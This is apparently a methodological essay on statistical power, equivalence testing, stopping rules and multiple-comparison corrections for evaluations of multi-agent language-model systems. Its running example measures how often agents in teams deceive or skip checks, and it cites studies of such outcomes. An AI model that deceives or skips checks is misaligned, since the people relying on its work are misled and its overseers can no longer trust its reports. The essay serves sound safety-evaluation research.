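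Multi-agent studies do not always follow this advice. *Model Capacity Frontier* (2026), which develops a framework for social simulations with language models, justifies its 16 configurations by the weakest effect observed across three metrics, 0.90 standard deviations of the paired differences. Sixteen configurations give 80% power to detect an effect of that size, using a stricter significance level to account for the three metrics. If the true effect is 0.60, power is only about 40%.

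In *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) compared five ways of organizing agents, including a debate and a sequential pipeline. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 played every role and forecast the outcomes of 100 prediction markets. Paired t-tests found no significant difference in forecasting error between any two arrangements. The researchers then projected how many markets each of the ten comparisons would need to detect the observed difference, at a significance level adjusted for ten tests. The four comparisons with the consensus-seeking arrangement would need 387 to 483 markets. Five others would need 1,120 to 2,514, and the last would need more than a million because the observed difference was almost zero.

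They also estimated that a significant result at the existing sample size would exaggerate the difference by a factor of about 1.5 to 1.6 for the consensus comparisons and 2.4 to 3.5 for the rest. The ranking is useful for deciding which comparisons to pursue. But both calculations assume that the observed differences are the true ones, so a study that relied on them would be risky. If the real differences are half as large, the consensus comparisons need four times as many markets, or about 1,500 to 1,900.

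### When the claim is that nothing went wrong

Many safety claims are claims of no difference, such as that a team is no more deceptive than a single agent. Low power favors these claims because it makes an experiment more likely to miss a real difference. For example, Zheng and colleagues found no significant difference in drift between agents that talked to each other and agents that reasoned alone. Judging by the reported intervals, the comparison had 80% power only for differences of at least 0.37 in Greenfield and 0.44 in Riverton, while the total difference between the main arms was about 0.91. Social interaction could have contributed more than a third of that total, and the comparison could easily have missed it.

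An equivalence test formalizes the earlier advice to decide in advance the largest difference that counts as negligible, here $\Delta$. Its null hypothesis is that the true difference is larger than $\Delta$ in either direction. Researchers run two one-sided tests, one against $-\Delta$ and one against $+\Delta$, and claim equivalence if both are significant. If each test uses the 5% level, this is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between $-\Delta$ and $+\Delta$, as List and colleagues explain.

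If the true difference is exactly zero, an equivalence test with 80% power needs

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.645+1.28)^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2} \approx \frac{17.1}{(\Delta/\sigma)^2}$$

games per arm. With the running example's standard deviation of 27 points, a margin of 5 points takes about 500 games per arm. With only ten, the 90% interval extends about 21 points to either side of the estimate, so even two identical averages could not establish equivalence within a narrower margin. If only an increase in harm matters, one of the two tests is enough, and the requirement falls to about 360 games.

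*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) illustrates the difference with a planned study of single agents, whose main experiment has 288 paired states from 144 tasks and three repetitions in each arm. That gives a standard error of 3.0 to 3.5 points and a minimum detectable effect of 8 to 10 points. Testing for equivalence within the planned margins of 5 points would take about 1,500 effective pairs, unless pilot data show that the pairing removes more of the noise. The design can therefore establish the direction of an effect, but probably not the absence of one. The paper corrects an earlier draft's minimum detectable effect of 4 to 5 points, which did not follow from the formula.

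If researchers treat the lack of a significant difference as evidence of similarity, a stricter significance level makes similarity easier to claim. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* compares 30 simulated runs with 30 periods of activity on Voat, a real forum. It uses 99% intervals and has at least 80% power to detect differences of 0.91 standard deviations or more. The simulation averaged 37.3 active users per day and the real forum 32.7. The paper marks these intervals as overlapping, but a t-test on the same figures gives a p-value of about 0.02. An equivalence test avoids this problem because a stricter level widens the interval, which makes it harder to fit within the equivalence margin.

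Researchers can make a null result more informative by checking that their measurements detect harm when it is present. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents decide differently about job applicants, borrowers and patients when only the name changes. They planted a large known disparity in the data and confirmed that their method recovered it. In a deception experiment, researchers could instruct some agents to lie and check whether the judge model detects the lies. Success would show that the measure can detect some deception, but not that the experiment has enough power to detect subtler effects.

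### Harms that never occurred

If no harm occurs in 30 games, the harm rate may still be close to 10%. Suppose the true rate is $p$ and games are independent. The probability of seeing no harm in $n$ games is $(1-p)^n$. The largest rate that the data do not rule out at the 5% level is the one that makes this probability 0.05:

$$(1-p)^{30} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.095$$

A convenient approximation for the upper limit is $3/n$. To bring it down to 1% takes 299 games without harm, and 0.1% takes almost 3,000. (This is a one-sided limit. The upper end of the two-sided Wilson interval for 30 games is slightly higher, at 11%.)

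The 30 games had eight agents each, and none of the 240 agents did anything harmful. Entering 240 into the formula would give an upper limit of 1.2%, but this assumes that agents in the same game are independent. The data cannot support that assumption, because without any harmful acts there is no variation from which to estimate an ICC. The safe limit remains 9.5% for the share of games with any harm, and therefore also for the share of harmful agents. If the judge model misses half of the harmful games, the limit doubles to 19%.

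Comparing two low rates takes even more data than bounding one. To detect an increase in the share of harmful games from 1% to 3% with 80% power, an experiment needs about 770 games per arm. With only 30 games per arm, the baseline has a 74% chance of producing no harmful games, and the more dangerous arrangement has a 40% chance. For harms this rare, an equivalence margin of 5 percentage points would be too wide to be useful, since it would allow the rate to rise from 1% to 6%.

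### Power by simulation

The formulas assume a simple comparison of averages. For mixed models, crossed designs or unusual outcomes, researchers can simulate the experiment instead:

1. Choose a true effect and realistic amounts of variation between scenarios, between games and between agents in a game.
2. Generate an artificial data set with the planned number of games, and analyze it exactly as planned.
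3. Repeat this many times. The share of significant results is the power.
4. Set the effect to zero and repeat. The share of significant results is now the false positive rate.

Power can differ between questions in the same experiment. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) varied four features of the files that hold a coding agent's instructions, with 50 runs per condition. In simulations based on its main data set, the power to detect a 10-point change was 99% for two of the features, 82% for file architecture and 70% for file size. The test for size was less sensitive than the test for architecture because size had more levels to compare.

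The fourth step can reveal a flawed analysis. An earlier draft of AgentFairBench compared the range of scores across six demographic groups with the difference between two repeated runs. The range was about 2.4 times as large, which Morla and colleagues at first took for a substantial disparity. They later proved that the expected ratio is 2.25 when there is no disparity, because the range of six random draws is larger on average than the difference between two. Someone who compared the range of deception rates across six models with the difference between two reruns would make the same mistake.

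In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, Yang and Shi (2026) compared a single customer service agent with a team of three: an orchestrator, a database agent and a policy advisor. An earlier study had suggested that teams help weak models and hurt strong ones. To test this, Yang and Shi planned to regress the team's gain over the single agent on a measure of the model's capability. They used 18 combinations of six models and three service domains, with 50 tasks per combination and three runs per task.

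Yang and Shi measured each model's capability by its scores in the other two domains, rather than by the single agent's score on the same tasks. The gain is the team's score minus that single-agent score. If the same score also measured capability, a single agent that happened to do badly would have a lower measured capability and a larger apparent team gain, so chance alone would create the predicted negative slope.

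They simulated 400 data sets for each setting, with variation between tasks fitted to earlier runs. With capability measured in the other domains, power was 0.94 for a slope of −0.30, meaning that the gain falls by 0.3 points for every point of capability, and 0.74 for a slope of −0.20. The naive measure had higher power for a slope of −0.20, at 0.99, but also a higher false positive rate. When the true slope was zero, the 95% interval lay entirely below zero in about 20% of simulations with the naive measure and 7% with the corrected one. The rate should be 2.5%.

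Based on these simulations, Yang and Shi planned to interpret a nonsignificant result as a slope weaker than 0.20. The real experiment gave a slope of −0.41 with an interval from −1.51 to 0.68, which is compatible with a steep decline, no change or an increase. The main analysis had only 12 usable combinations, but the larger problem was that the results varied far more than the simulation had assumed. The variance around the fitted line was 18.6 times what task sampling would produce, because particular models did unexpectedly well or badly in particular domains, a source of variation the simulation had left out.

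Yang and Shi therefore withdrew the planned interpretation. The width of the interval implies that the slope would have had to be about 1.5 for the experiment to have 80% power. The average result was much clearer, with the team doing 28 points worse than the single agent and an interval from 12 to 44 points worse. A multi-agent safety study would make the equivalent omission if it simulated random variation between games but assumed that the team arrangement has the same effect in every scenario. If researchers have no data on how much the effect varies, they can at least simulate several amounts of variation and check whether the design still has enough power under the pessimistic ones.

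### Stopping early or adding games

The t-test in the running example gave a p-value of 0.056. Running another ten games per arm and testing again would raise the false positive rate, which is why List and colleagues warn against doing so. Under the normal approximation, testing at the 0.05 level after ten games per arm and again after 20 gives a false positive 8.3% of the time when there is no effect. With five equally spaced tests, the rate is 14%.

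Group-sequential designs allow repeated tests by fixing the number of looks at the data in advance and using stricter p-value cut-offs. Pocock's design uses the same cut-off at every look, 0.029 for two looks or 0.016 for five. The O'Brien–Fleming design starts with a very strict cut-off and ends with one close to the usual 0.05. For two looks, its cut-offs are 0.005 and 0.048, so an experiment that runs to its full length loses little power.

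Such designs suit experiments with AI agents, because games finish quickly and researchers can run them in batches. With very few games, though, the p-value may be unable to fall below the cut-off for stopping. A permutation test on five games per arm cannot give a p-value below 0.0079. An experiment with looks at five and ten games per arm could therefore stop at the first look under Pocock's design, but never under an O'Brien–Fleming design, which sets a first cut-off lower than 0.0079.

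Stopping because a significant result has become unlikely does not create false positives, but the resulting small experiment gives no grounds for claiming safety. Stopping early for a significant result tends to exaggerate the effect, since experiments are most likely to stop when the estimate happens to be high. Researchers who are mainly unsure about the standard deviation can instead estimate it halfway through, without comparing the arms, and adjust the number of games, which hardly changes the false positive rate.

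List and colleagues also note that outsiders can rarely verify that an experiment followed its stopping rule. A dated plan and time-stamped logs of every game, including games from abandoned batches, would make this much easier.

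## Which tests should be counted together

The running example has 30 tests because it compares two arms on six outcomes for five models, and 30 is a low count for a multi-agent study. In *Multiple hypothesis testing in experimental economics*, List, Shaikh and Xu (2019) explain that economics experiments test many hypotheses because they have several outcomes, subgroups or treatments. Multi-agent studies have all three, with models and scenarios in place of subgroups. A third arm gives three pairs of arms to compare, which raises the count from 30 to 90, and a second scenario raises it to 180. Summarizing each outcome in two ways, such as the share of agents that deceive and whether any agent does, makes 360. Scoring every transcript with two judge prompts brings the total to 720 possible tests in one experiment.

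With no real effects, the average number of false positives rises from 1.5 in thirty tests to 36 in 720. If the thirty tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is

$$1-0.95^{30} \approx 0.79$$

The average of 1.5 false positives does not depend on the tests being independent, but the 79% chance of at least one does. Six outcomes from the same games are usually correlated. In the extreme case, a model's six outcomes always agree, so the study effectively has five tests and the chance of any false positive falls to 23%. A false positive on one outcome then appears on all six, which can look like strong corroboration even though all six reflect the same chance result.

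### Choices made after seeing the data

Counting only the tests researchers ran leaves out those they would have run if the data had been different. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argue that researchers more often run a single reasonable test but choose its details after seeing the data, and would have chosen differently with different data. They doubt that many researchers run test after test and report the best one. Choosing the details after seeing the data is enough to invalidate the p-value, even if the researchers truthfully report running only one analysis, because a p-value depends on what they would have done with other data sets as well as what they did with this one.

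One of Gelman and Loken's examples is a study of men's arm circumference and views on redistributing wealth. The reported effect was not significant among American participants on the questionnaire scale from the Danish part of the study, but it became significant once the researchers dropped two items that were unreliable in the United States. Gelman and Loken accept that such decisions may make perfect sense, but the decisions still depended on the data.

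The same thing can easily happen in the running example, where the t-test gave a p-value of 0.056. Suppose the researchers reread the baseline game with the most deceivers, five out of eight, and discover that a software error confused the agents in the first round. Excluding the game raises the difference between the arms from 25 to 29 percentage points and lowers the p-value to 0.025. Excluding games with software errors is a good rule, but here the researchers looked for errors only in a game that had weakened their result. They could have avoided the problem by checking every game for errors before computing any outcome.

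Choosing between two similar measures does less damage than choosing between unrelated ones, but it still does some. If the test statistics for two measures have a correlation of 0.71, the chance that at least one gives a false positive is 8.3%. (This is the same figure as for testing after ten games per arm and again after 20, because those two tests have the same correlation.)

### The claim defines the family

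A family is the set of tests over which researchers control an error rate. Let $R$ be the number of significant results in the family and $V$ the number of those that are false positives. The family-wise error rate is the probability of any false positive, and the false discovery rate is the expected share of false positives among the significant results, counted as zero when there are none:

$$\text{FWER} = \Pr(V \ge 1), \qquad \text{FDR} = E\!\left[\frac{V}{\max(R,1)}\right]$$

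If one of ten significant results is false, a family-wise error has occurred, but only 10% of the significant results are false. Controlling the false discovery rate therefore suits a search for leads, where a few wrong ones are tolerable. When there are no real effects, every significant result is false, so the false discovery rate equals the family-wise error rate.

Which tests belong in the family depends on what the researchers want to claim. The claim "The team arrangement made at least one of the five models more deceptive" is true if any of the five differences is real, so a false positive in any of the five tests can produce a false claim. Without correction, the chance of at least one false positive is up to 23% if the tests are independent. Researchers making this claim should therefore correct for five tests. They don't need to count tests on the other five outcomes unless they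 would have made the same kind of claim about whichever outcome came out significant.

By contrast, the claim "every outcome is within the safe bound" requires all six outcomes to pass their own tests. Each test must show that the increase in harm is smaller than a stated margin, as in an equivalence test. If the team arrangement actually pushes one outcome beyond its bound, the claim can succeed only if that outcome's test passes by mistake, which happens at most 5% of the time. Requiring the other five tests to pass cannot raise that figure, so no correction is needed. However, requiring all six to pass lowers power. If six independent tests each have 80% power, all six pass only 26% of the time. Getting back to 80% overall requires about 96% power for each test, which takes nearly twice as many games.

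Many papers mix the two kinds of claim. EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About Multiple Comparisons*, a guide for field experiments in politics, gives the example of a study reporting that treatments A, B, C and D had no effect but E did. A multi-agent version would be a study reporting that working in teams had no effect on four models but made the fifth deceptive. The claim about the fifth model needs a correction for all five tests, and the claim about the other four needs evidence that any effects are small, which nonsignificant tests do not provide.

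Researchers who declare a primary outcome in advance can count its test separately from the others. According to guidance from Australia's medicines regulator, the TGA (2024), no multiplicity concern arises when a trial defines its primary variables beforehand and declares all secondary variables supportive. The US regulator, the FDA, also requires no adjustment for exploratory outcomes, because they generally do not support definitive conclusions. In the running example, the researchers could declare the share of deceiving agents primary and average the difference between arms over the five models, which leaves a single primary test. They can still report the 25 comparisons on the other five outcomes as ideas to test in later experiments, if they state how many comparisons they made. If they make one of those comparisons the main result because its p-value is small, they can no longer report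 it without adjustment.

Boulesteix and Hoffmann (2024), in *To adjust or not to adjust*, turn this into a general rule that researchers should correct only when they use significance to choose which results to emphasize. A paper that reports thirty comparisons with equal prominence needs no correction, but one that highlights the three significant ones in its abstract needs a correction over all thirty. Readers can easily apply the rule by comparing the abstract with the results. But researchers can convince themselves afterwards that they always meant to emphasize the significant outcomes, so the paper recommends combining the rule with preregistration. *When to Adjust for Multiple Testing*, a later paper by Hoffmann, Lemster and colleagues, uses the same principle to decide which tests to correct together.

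### The dispute over routine correction

Some researchers reject most corrections for multiple comparisons. The best-known case against them is the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman's *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons* (1990). The usual argument for controlling error across a whole study is that readers act on its overall message, which can come from a single false positive. Rothman objects that correcting in this way treats chance as the default explanation for everything in the data, whereas science assumes that nature follows regular laws. In *Six Persistent Research Misconceptions* (2014), he allows that corrections would make sense for random numbers, and perhaps for experiments on psychic phenomena, but finds them hard to defend where real associations are expected.

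Frane (2020), in *Misguided Opposition to Multiplicity Adjustment Remains a Problem*, replies that corrections do not assume that every null hypothesis is true. Common methods limit the family-wise error rate even if only some are true, and without correction, two true ones are enough to nearly double that rate. For multi-agent experiments, Rothman's premise is plausible in a narrow sense. Giving agents a manager changes what every agent reads, so an effect of exactly zero is hard to believe. But even if false positives in the strict sense are rare, when the true effect is tiny, almost half of the significant results will have the wrong sign, and a paper could report that teams are more deceptive when they are slightly less so.

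Rothman also objects that corrections reduce false positives but make real effects harder to detect, and calls it absurd to accept this trade-off without estimating how common and how harmful each kind of error is. Frane answers that researchers should get power from larger samples or, if they can't, withhold their conclusions until a larger study confirms them. This answer is stronger for AI agents than for patients, because running another hundred games may take only a few hours. It is weaker for large simulations, where a single game may be expensive.

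Critics also say that families are arbitrary, since the same logic could put every test in a researcher's career into one family. Frane considers that extreme, but says that treating every test in isolation is extreme too. Choosing a family takes judgment, as does choosing a sample size. Tying the family to the claim removes much of the arbitrariness, because a paper's claims rarely cover a researcher's whole career.

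Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, share Rothman's doubt that effects are ever exactly zero, but they do not conclude that researchers should leave the results alone. They worry about estimates with the wrong sign or an exaggerated size, and propose a multilevel model, which moves the separate estimates toward their common average. The noisier an estimate, the further it moves. For model $j$ with an observed difference $y_j$ between the arms, the adjusted estimate is

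$$\hat\theta_j = \mu + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\text{SE}^2}\,(y_j-\mu)$$

where $\mu$ is the average effect over models and $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the true effects. Suppose one of five models shows a difference of 25 percentage points with a standard error of 12, the average effect is 5 points, and $\tau$ is 10. The weight is $100/244$, or 0.41, so the estimate falls to 13 points, and its 95% interval runs from about −2 to 28. A correction for five tests would instead have left the estimate at 25 and widened the interval.

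Their example is a program for premature infants at eight sites. If the program had no effect at any site, eight independent tests with a cut-off of 0.05 would give at least one false positive 34% of the time. The ordinary analysis found significant effects at seven sites. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the cut-off by the number of tests, left five, and controlling the false discovery rate left six. The multilevel model used the results from all the sites to improve the estimate for each one, which neither correction does.

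Multilevel models are attractive for comparing many models or scenarios on one outcome. With only five models, though, $\tau$ is hard to estimate, and the calculation above used an assumed value. If $\tau$ were 20 instead of 10, the estimate would be about 20 points instead of 13. It is also hard to justify pulling the effect on deception toward the effect on skipped checks, because they are different behaviors with no obvious common average. Multilevel models don't help with choices that researchers make after seeing the data either. In a 2014 blog post titled *In one of life's horrible ironies*, Gelman remarked on the apparent conflict between having written that multiple comparisons are usually no worry and now spending so much time worrying about them. The two positions are compatible because a multilevel model can handle all the comparisons it includes, but not the forking paths, which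 are comparisons that nobody wrote down.

### The cost of adding a hypothesis

A more recent argument makes the correction depend on what research costs. Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus (2026), in *A model of multiple hypothesis testing*, imagine a regulator who sets the rules for testing and a researcher who profits from significant results. Suppose each one is worth $b$ to the researcher, and an experiment with $J$ hypotheses costs $C(J)$. If none of the treatments work, tests at level $\alpha$ still give $J\alpha$ significant results on average. To keep the researcher from running worthless experiments for the sake of false positives, the regulator needs

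$$bJ\alpha \le C(J), \qquad\text{or}\qquad \alpha \le \frac{C(J)}{bJ}$$

Setting $\alpha$ as high as this allows keeps useful research worthwhile. If extra hypotheses cost nothing, $C$ is constant and $\alpha$ has to be divided by $J$, which is the Bonferroni correction. If each extra hypothesis costs as much as the first, $C$ grows in proportion to $J$, so $J$ cancels and no correction is needed.

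Real costs lie in between. In US drug trials, about 46% of the cost of an average late-stage trial is fixed. From this figure, Viviano and colleagues calculate cut-offs for a trial in which a single test would use 5%:

| Hypotheses | Cut-off based on costs | Bonferroni cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 3.2% | 2.5% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 1.7% |
| Unlimited | 1.4% | 0% |

In experiments that evaluate anti-poverty programs, doubling the number of treatments raises the total cost by only about 9% to 16%, so the significance cut-offs are close to Bonferroni's.

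Viviano and colleagues also found that, among experimental papers in five leading economics journals, the share that made some adjustment for multiple testing rose from 0% in 2010 to 39% in 2020. The count includes papers that combined several outcomes into an index, so fewer than 39% may have corrected their p-values. Almost all the experimental papers in 2020 tested more than one hypothesis, but most made no adjustment.

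In a multi-agent study, adding a model means running new games. Suppose writing the scenario and the judge prompts takes a fifth of the budget of a one-model study, and the games take the rest. Testing five models then costs $0.2+5\times0.8=4.2$ times as much as testing one. The cut-off for each model is $0.05\times4.2/5=0.042$, compared with 0.01 under Bonferroni. On this argument, researchers need almost no correction for the number of models.

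Outcomes are much cheaper to add, because a judge model can score a new one from old transcripts. The formula is meant for multiple treatments or subgroups, but if it were applied to six outcomes and each extra one added 2% to the cost, the cut-off would be 0.009, close to Bonferroni's 0.008. The 2026 paper leaves multiple outcomes to an earlier version, *(When) should you adjust inferences for multiple hypothesis testing?* (Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus, 2021), where the number of decisions matters more than the number of outcomes. If the results inform one decision, such as whether to deploy the team arrangement, the best procedure is to combine the six outcomes into one index and run a single test. If they inform several people with different priorities, each person gets a test of a suitable index, and when costs are fixed the tests need a Bonferroni correction for the number of people.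 A bank that cares mostly about deception and a hospital that cares mostly about skipped checks would each get one test with a cut-off of 0.025.

The weights in the index depend on why there are several outcomes. Scores from two judge prompts are two measures of the same deception, so the weights should make the combined score as precise as possible. Deception and skipped checks are separate harms, so their weights should reflect how much each matters. The weak point of the index for safety work is that a reduction in one harm can hide an increase in another. If a team arrangement raises deception by 20 points and reduces skipped checks by 20 points, an index with equal weights does not change. People who would not accept that trade-off need a separate limit for each harm, and therefore a claim that requires every test to pass.

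The earlier version also gives a rule that suits multi-agent work. Two hypotheses belong together if they share research costs, even if the results appear in different papers. If a research group publishes one paper on deception and another on collusion, both from the same transcripts, the tests in the two papers still belong to one family. Two experiments run separately may need no joint correction, even if they appear in the same paper.

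The cost argument is about incentives, so it is of limited use to a reader. With five models and fully proportional costs, it justifies five tests at the 0.05 level, but the chance of at least one false positive is still 23%. Someone who reads only about the worst of the five models needs the correction however much the games cost. The argument also assumes that researchers specify all their tests in advance and benefit from finding effects. A developer that tests its own agents may prefer to find no harm, and a stricter cut-off for harm makes that result easier to get. Viviano and colleagues mention that their framework can also cover precise null results. For such a developer, the strict test should apply to claims of safety, because those are the findings it benefits from.

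### Missed harms and false alarms

An example shows how to weigh the two errors against each other, as Rothman demands. Suppose six of the thirty comparisons involve a real 25-point increase in harm, the other 24 involve no effect, and every difference has a standard error of 12.1 points, as in the running example. Without correction, the tests produce 0.6 false alarms on average and miss 2.7 of the six harms. With a Bonferroni correction over all thirty, they produce 0.02 false alarms and miss 5.2 harms. The correction therefore prevents about 0.6 false alarms but misses 2.4 more harms, which is worthwhile only if a false alarm is at least four times as bad as a missed harm.

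If only one of the thirty effects is real, the correction prevents 0.7 false alarms on average and causes 0.4 more harms to be missed. It is worthwhile unless a missed harm is more than about 1.7 times as bad as a false alarm. Whether to correct therefore depends on how common real harms are, which researchers can seldom know before a first experiment.

A false alarm is often easy to correct in this field, because researchers can rerun the comparison with new games, but a missed harm can stay in a system that many people use. This favors screening without a strict correction and then repeating every flagged comparison in a new experiment. A false alarm has a 2.5% chance of reappearing in the same direction at the 0.05 level. The second experiment should be larger, since ten games per arm would again miss nearly half of the real harms, while 19 would detect about 80% of them. The follow-up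 cannot recover harms that the screening missed.

The preference for sensitive tests applies to warnings, but when researchers claim that a safeguard works, for example that adding a second manager reduces deception, a false positive is the dangerous error because people may rely on a safeguard that does nothing. A study that tries ten safeguards and recommends the one with the smallest p-value needs to correct for all ten comparisons, and should preferably test the winner again in a new experiment. The same study could reasonably use a looser cut-off to report that one of the ten seems to make deception worse, as long as the researchers chose both cut-offs before seeing the results.

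## Correction procedures and their cost in small experiments

A correction for multiple comparisons assumes that each p-value is valid on its own. In the running example, treating the 80 agents per arm as independent gave a p-value of about 0.0007. Multiplying it by 30, the number of tests, gives 0.02, so the result would remain significant after a strict correction, even though a t-test on the same games gives 0.056 before any correction. Researchers therefore have to choose the right unit of replication before they correct for multiple comparisons.

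### Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg

Suppose the six outcomes for one model have p-values of 0.001, 0.008, 0.012, 0.030, 0.041 and 0.20. The Bonferroni correction compares each p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, which is 0.0083 here. It works because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their individual chances. Six tests with a false positive rate of 0.0083 each therefore have a family-wise error rate of at most 0.05, no matter how the tests are correlated.

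Holm's procedure tests the p-values from smallest to largest, comparing the first with 0.05/6, the second with 0.05/5, the third with 0.05/4 and so on. When a p-value misses its cut-off, that result and all later ones are treated as nonsignificant. The cut-offs can loosen because each rejection is either correct, which leaves fewer hypotheses that could produce a false positive, or wrong, in which case the family-wise error has already happened. The procedure is valid under any correlation between the tests. It never rejects fewer hypotheses than Bonferroni, whose main remaining advantage is that it gives simple confidence intervals.

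The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate instead. With $m$ tests, it finds the largest $i$ for which the $i$-th smallest p-value is at most $0.05\,i/m$, then rejects the hypotheses with the $i$ smallest p-values. The idea is that a cut-off of $0.05\,i/m$ lets through at most $0.05\,i$ false positives on average, which is 5% of the $i$ significant results.

| p-value | Bonferroni cut-off | Holm cut-off | Benjamini–Hochberg cut-off |
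|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 |
| 0.008 | 0.0083 | 0.0100 | 0.0167 |
| 0.012 | 0.0083 | 0.0125 | 0.0250 |
| 0.030 | 0.0083 | 0.0167 | 0.0333 |
| 0.041 | 0.0083 | 0.0250 | 0.0417 |
| 0.20 | 0.0083 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

Bonferroni rejects two hypotheses, Holm three and Benjamini–Hochberg five.

The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee holds for independent tests and for a certain kind of positive dependence. Outcomes that trade off against each other can violate this condition. A stricter version, Benjamini–Yekutieli, is valid under any dependence. It divides every cut-off by $1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1m$, which is 2.45 for six tests, and would reject only the first hypothesis here. Benjamini–Hochberg also becomes more lenient when a family contains many real effects. The p-value of 0.041 passes only because four others are smaller. Adding outcomes that are certain to differ between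 the arms, such as the number of messages sent, therefore makes it easier for a doubtful result to pass.

A fourth approach is to test the outcomes in an order fixed in advance, each at the full 0.05 level, and to stop at the first nonsignificant result. The FDA accepts this "gatekeeping" without further correction. The test of the first outcome loses no power, but if the outcome with a p-value of 0.20 comes first, the researchers can't claim significance for any of the other five.

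Some evaluations of AI agents use these procedures. *GraSP* (2026), which introduces a method for combining the skills of language-model agents, applies Holm's correction to six comparisons and notes that two are near the threshold for significance. The p-values come from a bootstrap that resamples three runs and the tasks within them. Three runs are too few to estimate well how much results vary between runs, and Holm's correction cannot make up for that.

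### Corrections that reassign whole games

Bonferroni and Holm have to work for the least favorable pattern of correlation, so they waste power when outcomes are strongly correlated. Resampling methods take the pattern from the data. Westfall and Young proposed an early version, and Romano and Wolf later developed a more general one. Watson, Akinyemi and Hemming (2021), in *Permutation-based multiple testing corrections for p-values and confidence intervals*, adapted the Romano–Wolf method to medical trials that assign whole clinics or villages to a treatment. For a multi-agent experiment with two arms, the steps are:

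1. Reduce each game to one number per outcome, and calculate a test statistic for each outcome on a common scale.
2. Reassign whole games to the arms in every possible way, or in several thousand random ways. Each game keeps all its agents and all its outcomes.
3. For every reassignment, recalculate the statistics and record only the largest, ignoring the sign.
4. The corrected p-value for the outcome with the largest real statistic is the share of reassignments whose recorded maximum is at least as large.
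5. Set that outcome aside and repeat the comparison with the rest. If a later outcome gets a smaller p-value than an earlier one, raise it to match.

Moving whole games preserves both the correlation between outcomes and the correlation between agents, and the analyst doesn't have to estimate either.

If all five team games have more deception than any of the five baseline games, the p-value is 2/252, or 0.0079, the minimum possible. A Bonferroni correction for six outcomes raises it to 12/252, or 0.048. A resampling correction based on ranks leaves it at 0.0079 if all six outcomes rank the ten games in the same order, because the same two assignments are then the most extreme for every outcome. If the outcomes rank the games differently, each can have its own two most extreme assignments, and the corrected p-value can rise as high as the Bonferroni value.

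Watson and colleagues simulated trials with two uncorrelated outcomes, seven clusters per arm and no real effects. Without a correction, ordinary mixed models gave at least one false positive in 15.8% of trials. Uncorrected permutation tests did so in about 10%, as two valid independent tests should. The other 6 percentage points therefore came from unreliable standard errors rather than multiple testing. Applying any of the three corrections (Bonferroni, Holm or Romano–Wolf) to the permutation tests brought the rate down to about 5%. For one of the outcomes, correction widened the confidence intervals by 16% with Romano–Wolf and 22% with Bonferroni, so Romano–Wolf's resampling gave a modest gain. In another set of simulations, Bonferroni became too strict once the correlation between outcomes exceeded about 0.6.

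In their paper on multiple testing, List and colleagues use a bootstrap version that handles several outcomes, subgroups and treatments together. It resamples participants and converts each difference to a percentile of its own bootstrap distribution before taking the maximum, so that no outcome dominates because of its scale. The procedure always rejects at least as many hypotheses as Bonferroni or Holm would with the same bootstrap p-values. But its error rate is guaranteed only as the sample grows, and it assumes independent units. Multi-agent researchers would therefore have to resample whole games, and doing so gave a p-value that was far too small in the example with five games per arm.

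The permutation version is safer with so few games. List and colleagues caution that it may not be valid with more than two arms, but researchers can run it for each pair of arms and apply a Bonferroni correction across the pairs. *Multiple testing with covariate adjustment in experimental economics*, a later paper by List, Shaikh and Vayalinkal, extends the bootstrap procedure to gain power by adjusting for characteristics measured before the experiment. The extended procedure does not cover matched pairs, so it doesn't suit games paired by seed.

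### Combining outcomes into an index

Researchers can also avoid the correction by combining the outcomes into one index and testing only that. They usually score every outcome so that higher means more harm, divide each by its standard deviation, and average the results. For a permutation test, the standard deviation should be calculated from both arms together, so that it stays the same when the test reassigns games between arms. An outcome that never varies has a standard deviation of zero and needs a different scale, such as its original units.

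An index gains power when the effect is spread over many outcomes. Suppose the six outcomes have a correlation of 0.3 with each other and the team arrangement raises all of them by one standard deviation. Their average has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+5\times 0.3}{6}} \approx 0.65$$

so the effect on the index is 1.55 standard deviations, and seven games per arm give 80% power by the normal formula. Testing the outcomes separately with a Bonferroni correction takes 25 games per arm for the same power on each. If the arrangement raises only three of the six outcomes, the index needs 27 games per arm, and if it raises only one, the index needs 236. An index is therefore a poor way to find a single unexpected harm.

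Watson and colleagues reject composite outcomes for complex interventions, because the weights are arbitrary and a single number discards information.

### Hierarchical Bayesian models

Hierarchical model is another name for the multilevel models of the previous section, and statisticians call their pull toward a common average partial pooling. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, recommend Bayesian models of this kind for AI evaluations, including those with fewer than 20 data points. A simple version for comparing the harm rates of several models is

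$$y_j \sim \text{Binomial}(n_j, p_j), \qquad \log\frac{p_j}{1-p_j} = \theta_j, \qquad \theta_j \sim \text{Normal}(\mu, \sigma)$$

Model $j$ has $y_j$ harmful games out of $n_j$, and its log-odds of harm $\theta_j$ come from a distribution shared by all the models. The analyst specifies prior distributions for the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of this shared distribution, based on which values are plausible before seeing the data. The software combines these priors with the data into a posterior distribution for every quantity, and the range that holds 95% of the posterior serves as an interval. The UK AI Security Institute's *HiBayES* package fits such statistical models to logs from Inspect, the institute's evaluation framework.

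On GAIA, Luettgau and colleagues found that models tended to pass or fail a task on every attempt. A simple binomial model predicts fewer of these extreme results, so they extended it by giving each task its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution. This extension would suit multi-agent data particularly well, because giving each game its own deception rate would account for the correlation between agents in the same game.

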